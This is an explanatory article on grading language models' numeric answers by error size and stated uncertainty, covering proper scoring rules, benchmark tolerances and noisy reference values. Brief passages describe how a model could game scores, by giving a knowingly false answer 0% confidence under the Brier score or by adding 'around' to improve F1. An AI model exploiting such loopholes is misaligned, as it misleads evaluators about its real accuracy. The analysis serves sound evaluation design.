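# Scoring language models' numeric claims by the size of their error and the uncertainty they state

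## What it means to score a number by its error

Scoring a number by its error means grading it by its distance from the truth instead of marking it right or wrong. A *numeric claim* is a language model's statement that a quantity has a certain value or lies in a certain range. An evaluator grades the claim by comparing it with a *reference value*, which the evaluation treats as true but which may itself contain some error. Most evaluations of language models only mark answers right or wrong. Weather forecasters began developing a finer way of grading in 1950, and economists and epidemiologists have since adopted it.

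Suppose the reference value is 100 and two models answer 104 and 400. A marker who requires the exact number fails both. A marker can instead allow a *tolerance*, a distance from the reference value within which an answer still counts as right. With a tolerance of 5%, 104 passes and 400 fails. But 100.1 would also pass and 106 would also fail, so the marks don't record the size of the error. They don't record its direction either. A model that answers 104 for 100, 208 for 200 and 52 for 50 is 4% too high every time and still gets full marks.

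### What a model can state, and how to check it

The simplest numeric claim is a *point answer*, a single number such as 104. It doesn't show whether the model has a good source for the number or is guessing. An *interval* gives a lower and an upper bound and a *nominal level*, the probability the model assigns to the true value lying between them, such as 89 to 119 with 80% probability. A *predictive distribution* gives the most information because it assigns probabilities across all possible values, for instance as a bell curve centred on 104 with a standard deviation of 12. A reader can work out the interval from that curve, whose middle 80% runs from about 89 to 119, but can't work out the curve from the interval alone.

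If a model gives 80% intervals for fifty questions and the reference value falls inside 31 of them, its *coverage* is 62%. *Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a model states for its claims and how often those claims turn out true. This model is badly calibrated because its intervals are too narrow to contain the reference value 80% of the time.

A model can achieve good coverage with uninformative intervals, however. If it answered forty of the fifty questions with "between zero and a quintillion" and the other ten with something absurd, its coverage would be near 80%. Forecasts therefore also need *sharpness*, which is how narrow the stated intervals or distributions are. An interval from 95 to 108 is sharper than one from 20 to 500. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe calibration as a joint property of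 the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. They propose that forecasters aim to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

They also showed that a calibration check can fail to distinguish a good forecaster from a worse one. In their simulation, a computer draws a new centre each round from a standard bell curve, then draws the outcome from a bell curve around that centre with variance 1. One forecaster knows the centre each time. Another knows only the long-run record and issues the same wide curve every round. The usual check measures how much of each predictive distribution lay below the outcome and tests whether those shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 rounds both forecasters pass, although the informed forecaster's 80% intervals are about 2.6 units wide and the other's about 3.6. A third forecaster assigns each forecast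 at random to one of three students: one leans high, one leans low, and one states too wide a spread. This forecaster's shares are also spread almost evenly, because the students' faults cancel in the pooled result.

One might hope to fix this by reporting coverage and average width side by side. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tried three recipes for 95% intervals on a simulated series that is easier to predict at some moments than at others, with 100,000 intervals from each recipe. The last column of the table holds the average *interval score*, which adds to the width a penalty for each miss, in proportion to how far outside the value fell. (They count rewards, so the signs here are reversed to make lower better.)

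| Recipe for the interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the true uncertainty at each moment | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width for the required coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The recipe in the bottom row does best when judged only on coverage and width. But it does so by shrinking its interval to a single point exactly when the outcome is hardest to predict, which is the opposite of what a user would want. A score that combines penalties for width and for misses exposes this flaw.

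### Why a good score rewards an honest report

A *scoring rule* takes a predictive distribution and the reference value and returns a number, here always a penalty. Call the distribution the forecaster reports $P$ and the one the forecaster actually believes $Q$. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the average penalty the forecaster should expect when reporting $P$ while believing $Q$. In the form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use, the rule is *proper* if

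$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$.

The evaluator never sees $Q$, only the report and the outcome. But a forecaster who wants a low penalty will choose the report with the lowest expected penalty given its beliefs. Under a proper rule no report does better than the honest one, and under a strictly proper rule every other report does worse. "Belief" is a loose word for a language model, and nothing guarantees that a model is trying to minimise a score that played no part in its training or instructions. The inequality is still useful to the evaluator because it ensures that, on average, the score does not favour distorted probabilities over the right ones.

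Right-or-wrong marking is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. Gneiting and Raftery treat it as a rule that rewards a forecaster whenever the outcome they considered most probable occurs. A forecaster who is 51% sure of an outcome gets the same score as one who is 99% sure of it, so the rule gives forecasters no incentive to make their probabilities accurate, even though they can't gain by misstating them.

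An improper scoring rule can make forecasts worse. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead by running five versions of a weather model. The spread among the five was too small: typical errors were 1.55 times as large as it implied. They then calculated the factor by which a forecaster should multiply the spread to get the best score under each rule. Four strictly proper rules gave factors between 1.62 and 2.41, which would widen the forecasts. A rule that rewarded the probability placed within one millibar of the observed pressure gave 0.02, which would shrink a spread that was already too narrow to a fiftieth of its size. This rule applies a tolerance to a distribution, so it rewards forecasters for piling all the probability onto the centre.

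### Scoring a model on its probability of being right

The simplest strictly proper rule is the *Brier score*. The model states a probability $p$ that something is true, $y$ is 1 if it is true and 0 if not, and the penalty is $(p-y)^2$. If the model's real belief is $q$, its expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when $p = q$. The remaining penalty, $q(1-q)$, comes from the model's own uncertainty and stays the same whatever it reports. A model that is 70% sure expects a total penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50%, and 0.30 if it claims certainty. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, found the same split in a score for whole distributions, with one term rewarding honesty and the other "expertise or sharpness".

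Evaluators can apply this to any question with a right answer by asking the model for an answer and the probability that it is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models this way on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and five models scored worse than random guessing. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered 70.5% correctly, against 82.7% for the Gemini model, but nearly matched its score, at 0.105, by better judging which answers were likely to be wrong.

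A Brier score reflects more than calibration. A model that states 50% on every question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser who knows nothing. Only an average above 0.25 proves miscalibration by itself, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does. The score also grades only the stated probability, not the choice of answer, so a model can get a perfect zero by deliberately picking an option it knows to be false and giving it a 0% chance of being right. Accuracy therefore has to be reported alongside the score.

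The Brier score properly grades a model's confidence in a numeric claim, but it doesn't measure how far the claim is from the reference value. If that value is again 100 and answers within 5% of it count as right, a model that answers 104 with 80% confidence receives a penalty of 0.04. A model that answers 106 with the same confidence receives 0.64, and so does one that answers 400.

Sorting the possible values into bins and asking for a probability for each does not by itself make a score reflect the size of an error. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, gives an example with three ordered categories and the truth in the third. A forecast that puts all its probability on the second category gets the same Brier score as one that puts it all on the first, although the second category is closer to the truth. To reflect distance,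 a score has to take into account the values around the truth as well as the truth itself.

### Settled facts and open futures

One of the *ConfidenceBench* questions asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. If a model puts 25% on each of four colours, those probabilities reflect only its own ignorance, because the kiosk had a definite colour that anyone standing there could have seen. The same is true of uncertainty about most numeric claims, such as a boiling point, last year's exports or the length of a river. Uncertainty in a forecast of next year's exports comes partly from what the model doesn't know about the present, but also from what nobody can know yet.

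Whether a question tests forecasting or recall can depend on when the model's training data end. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with training data through 2025 is recalling history, not forecasting, when it answers a question about a 2022 election. In their tests, GPT-5.4 without search tools answered 69.2% of all the forecasting questions correctly, but only 52.7% of those that opened after its training data ended in August 2025. The later questions may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

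The arithmetic is the same for settled facts and forecasts. A scoring rule compares a stated distribution with a value, whether that value already existed or came into being afterwards. Matheson and Winkler call it the "revealed value". The lowest achievable score differs, however. On settled facts, a model with the right reference book can reach zero. If the chance of rain tomorrow really is 30%, no forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.21, so a score that would be mediocre on questions about river lengths is the best expected score on that forecast. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations.

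### Where the scores came from

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would tailor their forecasts to the scoring scheme. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wanted a scheme that gave them no reason for "hedging" or "playing the system". In his example, a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and it rained on three of the occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 they would have got by forecasting 30% every time. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice those of the modern yes-or-no formula.) According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy gave the first clear general statement of this requirement, known as propriety, in 1956. The word "proper" followed in 1968, apparently from Winkler and Murphy.

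These earlier rules scored forecasts of events and categories. Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score to Dunsmore in 1968 and to Robert Winkler in 1972. For whole distributions over a continuous quantity, there were already rules that used the probability density at the true value and ignored how much probability lay close by. Matheson and Winkler (1976), in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, developed families of rules for the continuous case. Their 1973 working paper takes the forecast probability that the value lies below each possible threshold, scores each of these as a yes-or-no forecast, and adds up the results. If the true value is 100, an answer of 104 is wrong only about thresholds between 100 and 104, while an answer of 400 is wrong about every threshold from 100 to 400. One member of this family is now called the *continuous ranked probability score*,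 or CRPS, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the most popular rule in meteorology for real-valued quantities.

Gneiting and Raftery combined this earlier work in their 2005 report, which became a much-cited article in 2007. They showed that, apart from technical conditions, every proper rule corresponds to a convex function and every suitable convex function yields a proper rule, so there are infinitely many proper rules. The choice among them matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, all proper rules rank the true distribution first but can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

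## How benchmarks mark numeric answers right or wrong today

Tests of factual knowledge usually mix numbers with names, places and dates, and mark them all the same way. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in late 2024 with 4,326 short questions, quickly became the standard test. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that they wanted each question to have a single indisputable answer so that grading would be easy. A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions require numeric answers to be "correct to the last significant figure" of the reference.

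This rule is strictest when the reference answer has many digits. The reference answer to one question, on the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, is 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, which is 46 too low, and the grader marked it incorrect. The same response would have passed if the question writer had recorded the answer as 2.1 million, so the tolerance depended on how precisely the reference answer was written.

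### Replacing the last digit with a range

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) dropped the rule in *SimpleQA Verified*. They cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, faulty reference answers and questions that leading models all got right. They also discarded numeric questions whose sources differed from the original answer by more than 5%. For the remaining numeric questions, they wrote an acceptable range into the reference answer, so the grader only has to check whether a response falls inside it. To set the width of the range, they sorted 201 numeric items into four groups.

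| Kind of number | Tolerance | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Very large quantities, generally above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |
| Identifiers, codes and data errors | Excluded | 16 |

One of the medium-sized quantities is the number of UN Volunteers who served in 54 United Nations missions, agencies, funds and programmes in 2019. The reference value is 8,282, and the new range is 8,199 to 8,365. A model's answer of 8,333, which is 0.6% too high, failed under the old rule but passes under the new one.

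To see how much such changes matter, one needs the benchmark's summary score. Like Wei and colleagues, Haas and colleagues report an *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions the model attempted. If a model attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right, this works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N + A}.$$

Adding the ranges raised the F1 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. The model attempts nearly every question, so the formula implies that about 20 answers went from wrong to right. Only 96 questions had received a range. If all the changes came from those questions, the benchmark had been marking a near miss wrong on roughly one in five of them. The 1.9-point rise is also larger than the 0.4-point gap between GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models, on the finished benchmark in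 September 2025.

The percentages are only a guide, and the people who set the ranges sometimes departed from them. For a 105 km cycle race, the accepted range is 103 to 107 km, nearly 2% either way. For the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738 degrees, it is 33.7586 to 33.8022, less than a tenth of a percent either way. A 1% tolerance there would have accepted places about 36 km from the city.

Where evaluators apply the percentages literally, the tolerance jumps from 1% to 5% at 10,000. A model's answer of 10,300 fails if the reference value is 9,990, because the accepted range ends near 10,090, but passes if the reference value is 10,010, because the range then extends to about 10,510. The error is about 3% in both cases. The 1% tolerance has no effect on whole-number counts below 100, because 1% of such a count is less than one.

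### What happens to a hedged number

The grader's new instructions include a made-up question about how many citations a paper has, with a reference value of 120k and a range from 118k to 122k. Answers of "100k" and "113k" are incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted, on the grounds that they "neither confirm nor contradict" the reference. An 80% interval from 110k to 130k would presumably also count as not attempted and earn no more credit than "I don't know", even though it contains the reference value and is far more informative.

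A model can still avoid a penalty by hedging. In the formula above, a wrong answer increases $A$ but not $C$, while an unattempted question changes neither, so adding "around" to a number that is 17% too low improves the score slightly. Attempting a question raises a model's score on average if its chance of being right exceeds half its F1. At an F1 of 56%, for example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right raises the score on average. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continually training frontier models that uses the benchmark, describes abstention as "neither free nor fatal" under this score.

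Some evaluators no longer give models the option of abstaining. Epoch AI, a research group, describes its own runs of the test on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. When given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has therefore told models that there is no penalty for being wrong and that they should give their single best guess. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes for a fairer comparison of what models know, because a model no longer scores lower for declining more often, but it also leaves no expression of uncertainty to grade.

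The benchmark *MUCH* treats hedges in almost the opposite way. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) collected 4,873 short answers from four small language models in English, French, Spanish and German, and split them into 20,751 pieces. Two OpenAI models labelled each piece true or false using a Wikipedia page, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both agreed. The labels are for testing methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to each word.

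The labelling rules require an exact match for dates, ranks and quantities below 100. For larger quantities such as populations and areas, an error of up to 10% is acceptable only if the answer contains "around", "approximately" or something similar. A bare number has to be exact. Applied to the citation question, with its reference value of 120k, the two sets of rules give these marks (the first entry for "around 113k" extends the instructions' own example of "around 100k"):

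| Answer | SimpleQA Verified | MUCH |
|---|---|---|
| 119k | Correct | Incorrect |
| 113k | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| around 113k | Not attempted | Correct |
| around 100k | Not attempted | Incorrect |

The MUCH rule is closer to how people use numbers, because it treats "around 113,000" as a weaker claim than "113,000". In effect, "around" allows an error of 10% either way. That allowance is the same whether the speaker means within half a percent or within half the total, and adding the word never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Training a model against this rule would therefore teach it to put "around" before every large number. The rule isn't proper in the sense described in the previous section, since it doesn't reward a model for using the word only when it is unsure. This does little harm in MUCH itself, where the labels are used to test methods for detecting uncertainty and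 not to rank models.

### What a pass rate says about official statistics

Recent results are poor on questions about official statistics, where numbers matter most. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) began with 100 questions about demography and health that native speakers wrote in Nigerian languages. Each question appears in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa, with versions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, which gives 1,500 items per model. The design separates language difficulties from missing knowledge, because a model that knows a figure but can't handle the question in Yorùbá should do better in English, while language should matter little if the model doesn't know the figure. Across eight models, accuracy on the Nigerian questions was 20% in English and 11% in Yorùbá. In English, accuracy was 49% on the British versions and 50%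 on the American ones, so missing knowledge explained more than language did.

The researchers then built sets of English questions for all 54 African countries and gave the 6,689 questions to Claude Opus 5. The model got 95.8% right on culture and 97.7% on politics, but only 26.0% on the 5,358 questions about statistics. Copying errors are unlikely to explain the result, because a program fetched each statistical reference value directly from the databases of the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys.

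Claude Opus 5 also judged the answers, including its own. Its instructions were to accept numbers that are "the same or very close", such as 89% for 88.9% and 59,597,542 for 59,597,300. The larger of these errors is about a tenth of a percent. The general instructions set no tolerance, so unless the notes on a particular question listed acceptable variants, the judge had to decide how to mark an answer that was 1% or 3% off. Afolabi and colleagues left checking its judgments with human graders or a second model to later work.

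We can therefore learn little from the 26% pass rate about how large the model's errors are or how far to rely on it. Suppose the model's percentage errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the judge accepts anything within 1%. A pass rate of 26% then implies a standard deviation of about 3%, which would be good enough for most uses. If the judge instead accepts anything within 5%, the same pass rate implies a standard deviation of about 15%. Or the model might get a quarter of the figures exactly right and guess the rest, in which case an answer could easily be four times too large.

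Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the statistical record is "almost entirely absent" from frontier models' knowledge. That may be right, but the pass rate can't establish it. They note that their two sources give different fertility rates, so they tied each indicator to one source. A model that had learned the other source's figure could fail by a small margin. Out-of-date knowledge is a less likely explanation for the failures, at least for Nigeria, because models did no better on questions about the 2006 census than on questions about a 2024 survey.

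The comparison with culture and politics has a related weakness. Only numeric answers, such as an infant mortality rate, can be nearly right, and this could explain part of the gap between 26% and 96%. The comparison between countries is more reliable because the questions and the judge stay the same. Under the bell-curve assumption, errors about Nigeria would be two to three times as large as errors about Britain, whatever the judge's tolerance was.

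*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Some questions ask for figures, such as a county's median household income, and count an answer as correct if it is within 2% of the reference value. Thirteen model configurations from 2024 and 2025 scored between 2.2% and 15.5% on these questions. The best score on the non-numerical questions, which draw on local news and online forums as well as official data, was 56.8%. However, a language model judged those answers and could accept different wording, while any numeric answer outside the 2% margin failed. The gap between the scores therefore reflects differences in marking as well as in knowledge.

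LocalBench's tolerance is known, so we can use the bell-curve calculation to estimate the size of the errors. The best score, 15.5%, would correspond to a standard deviation of about 10%. An error of that size in a county's median income is too large for an official report, but the answer is still approximately right. Gao and colleagues nevertheless infer from the low scores that current models may have a basic limitation in representing quantities tied to places. Real errors needn't follow a bell curve, and the models' errors may be much larger than this estimate. Someone would need to publish the errors to settle this, as the older WorldBench test of national indicators did.

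### Why a program should compare the numbers

Letting a language model decide what counts as "very close" is risky, as an example from *How Are Citations Wrong?* (November 2026) shows. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave eight models 1,453 sentences from scientific writing, each with the passage it cites. The models had to decide whether the passage supports the sentence and, if not, choose one of nine kinds of error. One passage reports that a new dataset yielded 1,593 annotations and an earlier one 1,315. The sentence citing it says the new dataset has 300 more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly calculated the difference as 278, but called 300 "a reasonable approximation" and accepted the citation, which human annotators had labelled a numeric error.

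The model's verdict differed from the annotators' because it allowed a different amount of error, not because it made an arithmetic mistake. Its instructions didn't settle how much error to allow. The verdict is defensible, since people do round 278 to 300 in conversation, but 300 is almost 8% too high. SimpleQA Verified would reject it, and the MUCH rules would accept "about 300" but not "300". When a judge picks its own tolerance, every score depends on that unstated choice, and two judges, or one judge on two occasions, may choose differently.

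In the same study, Liu and colleagues found that numeric errors were among the easier kinds for models to detect. With reasoning switched on, the models' F1 for that category (here a balance between catching real errors and avoiding false alarms) ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Models have trouble with close calls, as Haas and colleagues also found. They had SimpleQA's original grader mark the same responses ten times each, at a setting that makes its output more random, and read the responses whose marks varied most. Roughly correct numbers were one of the recurring causes of disagreement. In one example, the reference answer is that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, and the response gives three a minute, or 180 an hour.

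A language model is still useful for reading such a response. It can find the number in a paragraph, convert three a minute to 180 an hour, and recognise a refusal. An ordinary program can then subtract that number from the correct answer and apply the tolerance. The program always returns the same mark for the same two numbers, and anyone can look up the tolerance in its code. The model may still extract the wrong number or unit, so someone should check a sample by hand.

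Some benchmarks already use code to mark numeric answers. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI systems analyse data from experiments that map gene activity in tissue. For 36 of its 146 tasks, a program checks whether a number falls within a fixed tolerance of the reference value. The tolerance is in the units of the task, such as 0.1 for one measure of enrichment and 3,892 for a step that filters cells. The researchers chose tolerances to avoid penalising scientifically equivalent answers, such as those produced by a slightly different cut-off for discarding poor data.

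*SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) tests whether models can find patterns planted in public data tables. It combines direct checks with a language model where answers need interpretation, and it allows a relative tolerance of 5%. One question asks for the value of a variable at which its effect on the outcome peaks. The reference value is the average of the peak locations on two fitted curves, so requiring an exact match would make no sense.

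The same method could settle how to interpret the NaijaFacts result. Afolabi and colleagues have released every model answer and verdict, so a program could calculate the error of each wrong answer on the 5,358 African statistics.

### The case for right-or-wrong marks

Right-or-wrong marking has survived for good reasons. Anyone can understand that a model answered 56% of the questions correctly. Epoch AI reports the share of correct answers instead of the F1 score because it is easier to interpret. Right-or-wrong marking also allows one total for numbers, names and places. An average error would need a common scale for populations, fertility rates and kilometres, and it still couldn't cover questions such as who was governor of Assam in 1949.

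Right-or-wrong marking also copes well with extreme answers. Suppose a model gets nine figures exactly right and writes "billion" for "million" in the tenth. Its right-or-wrong score is 90%, but its average relative error is almost 10,000%, all of it from that one slip. Some error measures limit the effect of such outliers, but each requires evaluators to make and defend a choice.

For some numbers, the size of the error doesn't matter. A postcode with one wrong digit is as useless as one with every digit wrong. Nearly half of the 201 items in SimpleQA Verified require an exact match, which is reasonable for many of them. For example, if a basketball player appeared in 25 games in a season, an answer of 24 is a factual mistake.

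Right-or-wrong marking is also the correct choice when a decision depends only on whether an error crosses a threshold. A machine part that must fit to within a tenth of a millimetre either fits or doesn't, and a part that misses narrowly is no more use to the buyer than one that misses widely. Similarly, if a biologist would reach the same conclusion with any cut-off in a certain range, a score that distinguishes between those cut-offs measures something the biologist doesn't care about.

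But this argument only supports a tolerance that comes from the decision. The 1% and 5% tolerances in SimpleQA Verified depend mainly on the size of the number, and LocalBench applies its 2% tolerance to every county figure, from incomes to ballots cast. A charity planning a vaccination campaign may accept a population figure that is 10% off, but an official dividing parliamentary seats between regions would not, so a single right-or-wrong mark can't serve both. Even in SpatialBench, where the tolerances follow from the science, Workman and colleagues admit that "important nuance is sometimes lost" when pass-or-fail checks replace scientific judgement.

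Evaluators can record how far each answer is above or below the correct value and decide later which answers pass. From these errors, anyone can calculate the pass rate at a tolerance of 1%, 5% or 10% and check whether the passing answers were all slightly too high, but the errors can't be recovered from a list of right-or-wrong marks.

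## Choosing questions, reference values and the form of answer

Recording an answer's distance from the reference value is only useful if a closer answer is a better one. This is usually true of populations, inflation rates, building costs and travel times. If a bridge ends up costing 50 million, an estimate of 48 million is more useful to a planner than one of 30 million. It is not true of identifiers and small exact counts, as explained in the previous section, or of numbers fixed by law or agreement. If the voting age is 18, an answer of 17 is only 6% off, but it wrongly implies that 17-year-olds can vote.

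A benchmark can mix questions that suit scoring by distance with questions that don't. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) contains 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles. One is about the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces and suits scoring by distance. Another is about the yearly climate finance that developed nations agreed to provide by 2035. The reference value is $300 billion, a round figure that negotiators settled on. A model either has information about the agreement or doesn't, so an answer of $290 billion deserves little credit for being close.

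Calendar years and Celsius temperatures suit scoring by absolute error but not by percentage error, because their zero points are arbitrary. If a model answers 1910 when the correct year is 1949, it is only 2% off, but the error to record is 39 years.

A question can also fail to test uncertainty because every model has memorised the answer. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) avoided this by computing 178 statistics, most of them for randomly chosen subgroups in datasets on health, salaries and company funding. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level in a certain range. Probably nobody has published that figure, but a model can estimate it from what it knows about diabetes and weight.

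### When a close number is a different statistic

Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues (2026), in *AfriEconQA*, wrote 4,138 questions about 204 World Bank reports on African economies. In one of their tests, a search program gave the model five passages from the reports along with each question. Three of the resulting errors look tiny:

| Question | Reference value | Model's answer | What the answer refers to | Relative error |
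|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia's inflation rate in 2024 | 5.6% (December) | 5.5% | An average | 1.8% |
| Ghana's projected poverty rate in 2025 | 53.3% | 53.8% | A planning target | 0.9% |
| Malawi's loss of GDP in 2050 if present trends continue | 15.8% | 15.7% | A scenario with a wetter climate | 0.6% |

In each case the model copied a neighbouring figure from the right report. The benchmark allows a relative error of 1% on numeric answers, so it would accept the answers about Ghana and Malawi and reject the one about Somalia. But the Somalia answer is the easiest to defend, because the question specifies only "the inflation rate of Somalia in 2024", which could reasonably mean an average over the year. For Malawi, the model reported a figure for a different scenario from the one named in the question.

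Scoring by distance doesn't solve this problem, because all three answers would score very well. A reader who only wants a rough figure would agree with those scores, but the errors are small only because the two statistics happened to be close. In a country where inflation fell from 40% to 10% during the year, confusing the average with the December figure would produce a large error. To catch such confusions, evaluators can choose questions where the figures likely to be confused with the reference value are far from it. They can also store those figures so that a program can check whether an answer matches one of them exactly.

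The question should state the definition, place, period, unit and source. In an example from Qin and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.1 was asked to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027 without being told which boundary to use. It gave about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and offered to redo the estimate for the city proper, which has less than half as many people. A program that extracts only the number would lose the caveat about which area it covers.

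### How errors in the reference value change coverage

Even a precise question can have a faulty reference value. Two agencies may define unemployment differently, and a statistical office may revise last year's growth rate after the benchmark has recorded it. Someone may record a figure in thousands as millions or copy the figure for the wrong year. Rounding also adds a small error, since a published 5.6% can stand for anything from 5.55% to 5.65%. The rounding error matters only if the model's interval is about as narrow as that range.

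Three people checked 200 of Ajayi and colleagues' reference answers against the source documents, and a majority agreed on a verdict for 198. They judged 189 of these fully correct and the rest, about 5%, incomplete, wrong or unanswerable. The check covered only whether the document supported the answer, and the benchmark doesn't track later revisions.

Such errors make an honest model look overconfident. Suppose a model's uncertainty about each quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and this uncertainty is exactly right. Its 90% intervals extend $1.645\sigma$ either side of the centre. If the reference value equals the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $r\sigma$, the gap between the model's centre and the reference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The expected coverage is therefore

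$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With noise half as large as the model's own uncertainty ($r = 0.5$), coverage falls from 90% to about 86%. Noise a tenth as large has almost no effect, but noise as large as the model's uncertainty brings coverage down to about 76%. Because $r$ compares the noise with the model's uncertainty, the same reference values do more damage to the apparent calibration of a better-informed model.

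Suppose instead that 95% of the reference values are exact and the other 5% are so far off that they always fall outside the interval. Coverage is then 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. With both faults, coverage is about 82%, so an evaluator who observes 82% can't yet conclude that the model's intervals are too narrow.

The two faults need different remedies. Plain mistakes produce a few enormous misses, which someone can check by hand, starting with questions on which several models agree with each other but not with the reference value. The checker should also examine a random sample of the hits, because checking only the misses would correct the mistakes that lowered models' scores and leave those that raised them. Noise produces many narrow misses that checking cannot remove, but weather forecasters have developed ways to allow for it.

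### What weather forecasters do about noisy observations

Forecasters often run a weather model many times from slightly different starting points and treat the spread of the results as their uncertainty. Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, simulated such a system with 51 forecasts per occasion. If the spread is correct, the true value should fall outside the range of forecasts in only 2 of 52 cases, or 3.8%. When they added noise to the observations, far more of them fell outside the range, although the spread was still correct. The result looked almost the same as if the spread had been too small. Adding the same noise to the forecasts made the excess disappear.

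In a test with real ocean wave forecasts made three days ahead, over 25% of the buoy measurements fell above or below all the forecasts. Adding an estimate of the measurement error to the forecasts reduced that share to below 10%, so most of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the buoy measurements.

An evaluator can do the same with a language model's predictive distribution. If the model states a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 and the reference value has noise with a standard deviation of 6, the program should widen the curve to $\sqrt{12^2+6^2} \approx 13.4$ before scoring it. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that without this step even proper scoring rules reward good forecasts of the observation instead of the truth. A model that reports 13.4 would on average score better than one that honestly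 reports 12.

Ferro's alternative is to correct the score and leave the forecast alone. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, give the corrected version of the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the reference value. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a reference value $y$ and noise with standard deviation $\omega$, it is

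$$\log\sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2-\omega^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac12\log 2\pi.$$

The noise adds $\omega^2$ to the squared error on average, so the formula subtracts $\omega^2$. The average score is then the same as if the evaluator had known the truth. This helps when reference values differ in quality. Widening the forecast keeps the score proper, but as the textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains, a proper score can still misrank forecasts checked against references with different amounts of noise. Naveau and Bessac offer a second correction that varies less from case to case, but the evaluator must know how the true values are distributed to use it.

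Both methods need an estimate of the noise. Surveys often come with standard errors, and Renda and colleagues calculated one for each of their statistics. The methods also assume that the noise is independent of the forecast, which is doubtful for language models. A model that has read the published figure will repeat any error in it, and widening the model's distribution would make the model look too cautious.

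Often the simplest solution is to ask for the figure in a specific edition of a named source. The published number is then correct by definition, so only copying errors can make the reference value wrong. But the test then measures knowledge of the source, which may not be what users care about.

### Five ways to obtain a model's uncertainty

An interval is the simplest option, because the model only has to write two numbers. The prompt must name the probability that the interval should contain the true value. GPT-5.1 gave a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million with its Montreal forecast, but it stated no probability, so nobody can tell whether the range was too narrow. Naming a probability also changes the answers. When Qin and Andriushchenko specified 90% instead of leaving the level open, coverage rose from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6.

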